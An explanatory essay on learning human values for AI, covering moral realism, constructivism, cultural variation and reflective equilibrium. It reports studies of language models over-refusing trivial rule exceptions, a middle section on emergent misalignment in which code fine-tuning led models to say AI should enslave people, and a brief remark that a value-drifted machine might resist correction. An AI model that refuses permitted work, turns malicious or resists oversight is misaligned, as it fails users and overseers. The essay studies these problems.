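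None of the language models was very human-like, and even the best had a correlation of only 0.40 with human similarity judgments. People may also have judged two actions similar partly because both seemed equally bad, in which case the similarity judgments already included some information about the moral ratings. The results support the practical claim that a machine needs less instruction if it groups actions as people do, but they don't show whether the participants' moral ratings were right.

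### When to break a rule

A friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and spend no more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), 92 per cent of participants said they would buy it. Most language models refused. Asked to reason about the consequences, GPT-4o answered that spending the extra cent could upset the friend.

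The researchers gave 303 Americans ten such scenarios, each with six versions that broke the rule by different amounts. People's answers depended on the amount. About 91 per cent refused a delivery 15 miles outside a restaurant's delivery area, but 60 per cent accepted one a hundredth of a mile outside. The models refused nearly all exceptions, large or small.

The team then fine-tuned two models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples. Some examples contained only people's yes-or-no decisions, while others included their explanations. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and people's.

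| Fine-tuning | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Decisions only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Decisions with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations than from 303 decisions without explanations, and DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. Gemini's results don't support this conclusion, since it did slightly better with decisions alone. Both models applied what they learned in one scenario to others, such as from grocery prices to returned shirts. Because the original models refused almost everything, becoming more lenient would also have brought them closer to people's decisions, but the researchers tested this explanation and rejected it. Both models are old, and later ones may handle exceptions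 better without this training.

A model can also match people's decisions while missing the rule behind them. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studied how people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents and ignore how many. As an invented example, suppose a woman gives a patient two points for having any dependents and one point for each year of waiting. A standard model might give one point per dependent and one per year. If every patient she has judged had either no dependents or two, both rules fit her decisions equally well.

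Now she compares Ann, who has one dependent and has waited four years, with Ben, who has four dependents and has waited three. By her own rule Ann leads by 6 points to 5, while the standard model puts Ben ahead by 7 to 5. A common formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(Ann) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Ann's score − Ben's score))).

Her own rule gives a 73 per cent chance that she will choose Ann, and the standard model gives 12 per cent.

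Cousins and colleagues build two-stage models to capture such rules. The first stage learns how a person simplifies each fact about a patient, and the second combines the simplified facts. The researchers report that these models predict people's choices at least as well as earlier ones. But the models also satisfy conditions the researchers consider desirable, such as that the order of the patients makes no difference. The models therefore leave out any tendency a person has to favour whichever patient comes first.

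### When a narrow lesson spreads too far

Explanations about the price of flour changed how GPT-4o treated other rules, which the researchers welcomed. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a harmful change after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were then malicious, including claims that AI should enslave people. They called this emergent misalignment.

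They also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of flawed code, but in this version the users said they needed it for a computer security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses that this mostly removed the broad effect, although the code was nearly identical. The broad effect was therefore connected with the apparent intention behind the code.

One explanation is that a language model learns from human text how many kinds of people write, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning it on treacherous code strengthens its tendency to write like the malicious ones on any subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports evidence for this from experiments on a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero.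 Adding it to a model without fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, then tested them on 822 unrelated prompts. The closer a prompt was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's representation, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Distance made no such difference when the researchers instructed a model to play an evil character. Presenting the same fine-tuning content as program code rather than advice roughly halved the misalignment.

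For three of the four data sets, however, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for harmful answers. The two explanations may be compatible, because instructing a model to play a character need not have the same effect as creating one through fine-tuning. Both explanations attribute the outcome to representations the model had before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

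Researchers still disagree about the cause, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Some apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability.

### Is this how people generalise?

In one respect, this generalisation resembles how people judge character. A homeowner who discovers that an electrician has hidden faults in her wiring will probably distrust his invoices too, but she won't if he hid the faults in a training centre so that apprentices could practise finding them. The purpose of the flawed code made the same difference to Betley's models. They probably learned this association from human text, since the flawed code never mentions enslaving anyone.

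But the homeowner draws a conclusion about the electrician without becoming dishonest herself. An apprentice who learned to copy the electrician's faulty wiring would pick up a bad habit, but would be unlikely to start recommending the enslavement of humanity. Some other results are even stranger. In 2025 Woodruff found that fine-tuning a model on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, could also produce emergent misalignment. Few people would expect bad medical advice from someone just because he liked such music. Most people also wouldn't think that bad advice reveals less about its author when he writes it as code.

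So these models seem to have learned human associations without learning how far people would extend them. A more direct test would show people the same examples, ask them how whoever wrote them would answer each test question, and compare their predictions with the fine-tuned model's answers. Until someone runs such a test, the similarity to human judgments of character is suggestive at best.

### Copying the judgments or the process behind them

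Christiano's scheme and the fine-tuning experiments start from judgments that people have made or would make. Another approach is to reproduce whatever generates those judgments. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that a single utility function loses the hierarchical structure of people's values. For example, two men may both prefer running to watching television, one for his health and the other because he runs with a friend. If the friend moves away, a machine that has learned only the men's rankings can't predict which man will stop running.

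An essay in Asterisk magazine describes AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's theory of how human values develop. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and reactions that guide this learning.

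The difficulty is explaining how innate circuits could respond to learned ideas. A scientist may feel shame after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, but evolution can't have built in the concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. For instance, a baby laughs when an innate circuit detects slight danger in a safe situation, such as tickling. An assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before laughter, and as the child's concepts develop, it connects laughter with jokes and awkward conversations.

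If that is right, people extend their values to new cases because old reactions become attached to new concepts. A machine that worked similarly might react to an unfamiliar kind of humiliation without having been given any human judgment about it.

The essay contains some indirect evidence for Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution put most of its detailed instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different training signals to different parts of a learning centre. These findings fit the theory, but they would also fit other theories with many innate signals. According to the essay, Byrnes's account of particular social instincts is not fully worked out, and testing it may require mapping the brain on a very large scale.

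Byrnes thinks that today's language models won't lead to general intelligence and that researchers will eventually build systems more like the brain. If he is wrong, the theory may be of little use for AI safety. Even if he is right, engineers would still have to choose the innate signals, and the human steering subsystem produces selfish motives as well as kind ones.

Good innate signals wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a child feels distress whenever another child cries. An assessor could learn to predict this distress from the thought that someone is suffering, or from the sight of a wet face and the sound of wailing. Both fit the child's early experience, but they lead to different predictions when an adult grieves in silence or an actor weeps on stage. Which one the assessor learns depends on further experience and on the inductive biases of the learning subsystem. An engineer who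 copied only the steering subsystem could therefore end up with a machine that responds to the actor's tears but not to the adult's silent grief. She could try to distil the missing biases into the learner's starting weights, as McCoy and Griffiths did for language, but she would first have to write them down as a prior, which is much harder for suffering than for strings of letters.

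## What if human biases about value are mistaken, or differ between people?

If the engineer did write that prior down, her machine would recognise suffering where people do, but it would also miss any suffering they overlook, as many did for centuries with the pain of foreigners and farm animals. Whether that would be a mistake depends partly on whether moral judgments can be true or false independently of people's attitudes.

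### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution poses a serious problem for moral realists, who on her definition hold that some values don't depend on anyone's attitudes, even those they would have after reflection. She starts from judgments people make almost everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to return favours. Creatures who felt the opposite would have left few descendants.

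She claims that people inherited simple tendencies, such as feeling drawn to protect their offspring, rather than moral opinions. These tendencies then steered the opinions people formed. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs fathered by rivals, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different too.

The argument runs:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
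2. If selection had no connection with moral truths that are independent of our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our moral judgments were true.
3. If selection favoured ancestors who grasped such truths, the truths should appear in the best scientific explanation of what people value.
4. They don't appear in it.
5. So realists must accept either an extraordinary coincidence or the conclusion that most of our moral judgments are probably false.

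Step 4 relies on a difference between two explanations. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. Adding that these parents were right explains nothing more. But we can't explain why it helped foragers to think a mushroom was poisonous without mentioning that it was poisonous.

Street also points to in-group favouritism, the tendency to treat members of one's own group better than outsiders. Natural selection easily explains this tendency, since ancestors who helped their own group mostly helped relatives and people likely to help them in return. Anyone who thinks evolution equipped us to detect moral truths has to explain why it also gave us a strong tendency that many people now consider wrong.

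Some realists defend the idea that selection tracked moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma whether a certain normative claim is true or false, so the dilemma gives them no new reason to worry.

The philosopher David Enoch proposed another explanation for why evolved human values might match what is good. If survival is usually good, then evolution led people to value good things by leading them to value whatever helped them survive, even though nobody detected their goodness. But this explains the match only to someone who already accepts that survival is good, and evolution would have made us think so whether or not it was true. Defending induction by its past success is similarly circular,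 though we can at least observe when inductive predictions fail.

The dilemma is much less of a threat to constructivists. On the version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has that reason would survive a test against all her other evaluative judgments. Evolution shaped many of the judgments she starts with, but there is no independent truth about value that they could fail to match. She can still be mistaken. If she thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment, but would give up that view after testing it against her other judgments, then she is wrong about outsiders now. The dilemma therefore weakens the evidential claim about value but leaves the constitutive claim mostly intact.

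Pain is the hardest case for Street, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation. The sensation no longer seems to give him a reason to stop it. If we refuse to call it pain because he doesn't mind it, then the badness of pain depends on how the sufferer reacts. Some realists would accept this, because they deny only that value depends on people's beliefs and judgments. A machine built on either view would have to learn about pain from both creatures' reactions to it and people's opinions about whose pain matters.

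### When a machine reads the same argument

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, ask what arguments like this imply for the values of AI systems. They compare a debunked value to a belief caused by a pill. If you learn that somebody gave you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it.

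The most ambitious version of the argument is that evolution has made all our values deeply mistaken and left us no way to correct them. If so, nobody could say which values a machine ought to have. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, wouldn't help, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. Narrower versions apply to only one kind of value, such as retribution or the preference for our own species, so we could still use our other values to correct it.

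The issue remains even if a designer aims only at what people prefer, because people may want their machines to consider the best evidence about where human values came from. If the machine combines many people's preferences, such evidence might also change whose preferences count. For example, Dale and Saad suppose that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of partner their ancestors could cooperate with, which would be a poor reason for leaving digital minds out.

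They also deny that constructivism gives complete protection. Someone might believe that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if she reflected on all the facts, including facts about evolution. By her own standard, evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. Her problem is much smaller than the realist's, because she rejects one value on the basis of others that she keeps.

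In practice, a machine might start with suitable values and then change them after encountering a debunking argument. Hiding such arguments from a capable system with internet access is unlikely to work, and training it to accept only the good ones could also go wrong. A system that learns to reject favouritism towards our own species because that favouritism grew out of tribal feeling might also reject the special importance of friends and family. Dale and Saad would rather have a machine that changes its values too little than one that changes them too much, because people can correct the first mistake later, but a powerful machine whose values have changed for the worse may not let them correct it.

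One proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when its members largely agree. In the simplest illustration, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers give them invented evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The plan is rejected if any member votes against it.

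The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each member would wrongly approve a killing 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three approve in one case out of 1,000. If they react identically half the time and independently otherwise, all three approve in about 50 cases out of 1,000. Three copies of one network are unlikely to err independently, and even models from different companies have made strongly correlated errors in forecasting. Requiring agreement also favours doing nothing, which Dale and Saad admit is unsafe in some settings, such as driving on a motorway.

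### From what people do to what they ought to do

Hume's point that facts alone don't establish what ought to be done counts against copying people's values. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, use this point to distinguish two kinds of alignment. Mimetic alignment takes a machine's values from observations of people, such as their choices, survey answers or words. Anchored alignment ties its behaviour to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except in a few recognised cases, such as when a gunman asks where your wife is.

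Kim and colleagues' best-known example of mimetic failure is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began sending similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. Imitation sometimes works, as it did for another team's robot wheelchair, which learned to keep right by watching pedestrians. The wheelchair behaved well because those pedestrians did, and Kim and colleagues suggest that it might learn to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

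A designer could close the gap between "is" and "ought" by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept that this makes the argument valid, but they think the premise is bad, because most people cheat a little and people don't want all the values they see in others.

In-group favouritism is a good test of the distinction. Suppose a relief agency trains a program on its volunteers' decisions about emergency housing. Among equally needy families, the volunteers house 80 of every 100 from their own region and 50 of every 100 from elsewhere. A program that imitates the volunteers perfectly will keep that gap. It will also have to judge families of kinds the volunteers never considered, such as those who moved to the region last year. The more human its inductive biases are, the more closely it will sort these families into insiders and outsiders as the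 volunteers would.

An anchored program needs a principle that rules this out, which is harder to find than it looks. Kim and colleagues describe a test called the generalisation principle, which requires that an agent could still act on her reasons if everyone who shared them did the same. Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would install better security and I could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

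Suppose a volunteer houses families from her own region first because they come from her region. She could still do this if volunteers everywhere did the same, so her favouritism seems to pass that test. Kim and colleagues also require actions to produce as much total welfare as the permissible alternatives. This would rule out her favouritism if outsiders needed housing more, but not if both families needed it equally. To object to the unequal treatment itself, we need something like fairness. How humans apply "fair" to new cases may help determine what counts as fair, so an anchor that includes fairness brings human judgment back in.

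Kim and colleagues include a role for observation in what they call hybrid alignment. In some countries, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make way. A machine needs information about this local custom to apply a general principle about not endangering people, but that doesn't make the custom right. Similarly, a program could learn from the volunteers what makes a family's need urgent, while its designer rules out using the family's origin.

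The objection is therefore decisive against pure imitation. It has less force against a value learner whose designer has given it a rule for which human judgments to act on, but the designer still has to defend that rule. If the rule is to do whatever the volunteers would approve of, and they approve of the gap, the machine will keep it.

### Which humans set the standard?

Volunteers in another country might have treated outsiders better, or counted different people as outsiders. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan warned that psychologists were basing claims about the human mind on a very unusual sample of people. An earlier survey of leading journals had found that 96 per cent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12 per cent of the world's population. Henrich's group called these participants WEIRD, short for Western, educated,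 industrialised, rich and democratic.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Average offers in 15 small-scale societies ranged from about 26 to about 58 per cent of the sum. An AI developer who took American students' offers as the human standard of fairness would have picked one point in that range.

A language model may end up at such a point without anyone intending it. In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues, including Henrich, gave GPT a large international survey of values and compared its answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of about −0.70. Newer models may differ, but fine-tuning could easily repeat the problem. For example, the people whose decisions were used to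 teach GPT-4o to make exceptions were all American.

Researchers can also overstate how much people vary. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the fins at their ends point in different directions. A 1960s study reported that American students had to make one line about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while the illusion hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari. Henrich's group cited this as evidence that even basic perception varies. A popular explanation was that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read the fins as corners.

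Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged that explanation in 2025. They pointed out that some other animals experience the illusion, that it works with curved shapes and by touch, and that people born blind experience it almost as soon as they gain sight. They also argued that the old cross-cultural results were inconsistent and came from seriously flawed studies. If they are right, people do share this bias, and its most famous counterexample resulted from how researchers measured the illusion.

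People who judge in the same way can also give different answers. In two of the 15 societies, the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people often offered more than half and the other player often refused. The usual explanation is that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Many people elsewhere would understand not wanting to owe a stranger a favour, and might also refuse a large offer if it came with the same obligation. A machine that learned only the typical offer from each society would miss this shared reluctance.

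This reply works when circumstances explain the difference, but sometimes people simply disagree. For requests and customs, the standard can be local. A household robot should follow the household it works for, and who goes next in a queue can depend on the country. Local standards don't work when the dispute is about how a group treats other people. Voting doesn't solve this either. Kim and colleagues mention a convention in the 1830s where Pennsylvania's delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. A machine that learned from that majority would have learned in-group favouritism.

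### Keeping only what people endorse on reflection

Most people who want to defend the human standard against these objections would keep only the biases that people endorse after careful thought. This is reflective equilibrium again, applied to values instead of rules of inference. A volunteer might believe that families from her own region should come first, that nobody deserves worse treatment because of their birthplace, and that she would resent losing a home because of hers. She can't comfortably keep all three, so if she holds the last two more firmly, she will give up the first.

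Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", applies a similar idea to a whole species. A powerful AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act on the wishes that converged. The system would disregard the volunteers' preference for their own region if better-informed versions of the volunteers and of the families they turned away would agree to reject it.

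Nobody knows how far human wishes would converge, or whether the process would have a single result. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on an AI alignment forum, raises both doubts and reports that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The prediction also requires a system to generalise enormously, to people who will never exist. If its inductive biases led it to predict them wrongly, no observation could correct it.

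Reflection has a deeper problem, which takes the form of a regress:

1. Some human biases about value may be mistaken, so people should reflect and keep only those they endorse.
2. Reflection consists of judging some values by others.
3. The values doing the judging are also products of human biases, and may also be mistaken.
4. Checking them requires more reflection, which relies on human biases again.

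Street compares this kind of reflection to cleaning contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Extrapolating our values has the same problem, because we use our present standards to decide what kind of people we wish to be.

This is a serious objection for a realist, since a person with mistaken values may become perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The realist's best answer is that nobody can examine all their beliefs from the outside, on any subject, and that reflection has still exposed real errors. For example, many people gave up the view that outsiders matter less because it conflicted with their other beliefs. But the realist has to trust that those other beliefs were closer to the truth.

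The regress does no such harm to a constructivist, because she thinks there is no further truth that reflection might miss. Her problem is that people may reach different conclusions. A second volunteer might feel the same conflict but be more certain that her own region comes first. She could resolve the conflict by deciding that birthplace does matter, and that she would have no right to resent a stranger who preferred his own neighbours. Her views would then be as consistent as the first volunteer's. If the correct answer is whatever survives a person's own reflection, the two volunteers have different correct answers, and the agency still has to decide how to program its machine.

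### Could evolution define human values?

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have as social animals, including the shared feelings about fairness that help large groups cooperate. This definition is meant to give value learning a firmer starting point, because a machine could then investigate what "human values" means as a scientific question. By the post's own account, evolutionary psychology is immature, and many of its hypotheses are plausible but untested.

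On this definition, human values form a partial ordering, meaning they rank some outcomes but not others. Nearly everyone ranks human extinction at the bottom, but people's evolved intuitions may not rank a society with more individual freedom against one with more social cohesion. One utility function could score extinction, the freer society and the more cohesive society 0, 1 and 2, and another could score them 0, 2 and 1. Both are consistent with people's shared intuitions, so a machine could use either, and different societies could choose differently.

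The definition also explains how human values can be mistaken. People love sugar because it was scarce when that taste evolved, and now it makes many of them ill. But evolutionary psychology doesn't determine whether a machine should respect the craving or the wish to stay healthy. The post falls back on what people would say if they knew more and thought faster, so it has the same regress as Yudkowsky's proposal, and one commenter calls it a continuation of that proposal, not an alternative.

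Another commenter objects that evolved values include ambition and the drive to dominate, and that anyone who derives values from evolution is likely to arrive at tribalism, since concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The author replies that our ancestors did think tribally, but that in a connected world with nuclear weapons it makes sense to count the whole species as the tribe, along with its pets. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on the need to avoid disaster rather than on evolved values. Our ancestors had no nuclear weapons, so selection could not have favoured this wider loyalty for that reason.

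The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI systems deserve moral weight. The post says that people should give moral weight only to evolved beings, since designers can build an AI system that doesn't want moral weight, and calls it a dangerous mistake to treat such a system as if it had evolved. A critic answers that the suffering of any sentient being matters, and that they would still believe this if it counted as an error under evolutionary theory. This intuition is as human as the ones the post relies on, so dismissing it requires a reason to rank survival above compassion, which an account of how both evolved doesn't provide.

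### What a value learner could leave out

A machine could lack many human biases without changing what it is meant to learn. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people who cheat tend to forget the moral rules they broke. A machine should account for this tendency, since it affects what people say about themselves, but need not share it. The same goes for a gambler's expectation of tails after a run of heads, and for a dieter's habit of discounting later rewards, if she regrets it. These biases affect what people believe or how well they pursue what they want, so a machine can correct for them and still serve the same wants.

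Other biases determine what the machine is learning about. They include the way people apply thick concepts such as harm, and the tendency to treat a creature's efforts to escape a sensation as a sign that the sensation is bad for it. If designers removed these biases to make a machine more impartial, its judgments might still be consistent, but they would no longer be about harm or suffering.

In-group favouritism falls between these cases because it covers several habits. The relief agency can remove the preference for local families and still have a recognisable idea of need, and many volunteers would probably approve if they saw the figures. Removing a parent's special concern for her own child would be a much larger change. Most people endorse that concern on reflection, and a machine that ignored it would misunderstand much of what parents want. The evolutionary explanations of the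 two habits are similar, so a designer can't use them to decide which to keep. She has to rely on what people say when they consider each habit separately, and allow them to change their minds.

Retribution is a harder case because people who have reflected on it for years still disagree. Many people think a murderer deserves to suffer even if his suffering protects nobody, while others think this is an ancient impulse that we should outgrow. A machine without the impulse would have a theory of punishment that the first group thinks leaves out justice, and a machine with it would inflict suffering that the second group considers pointless.
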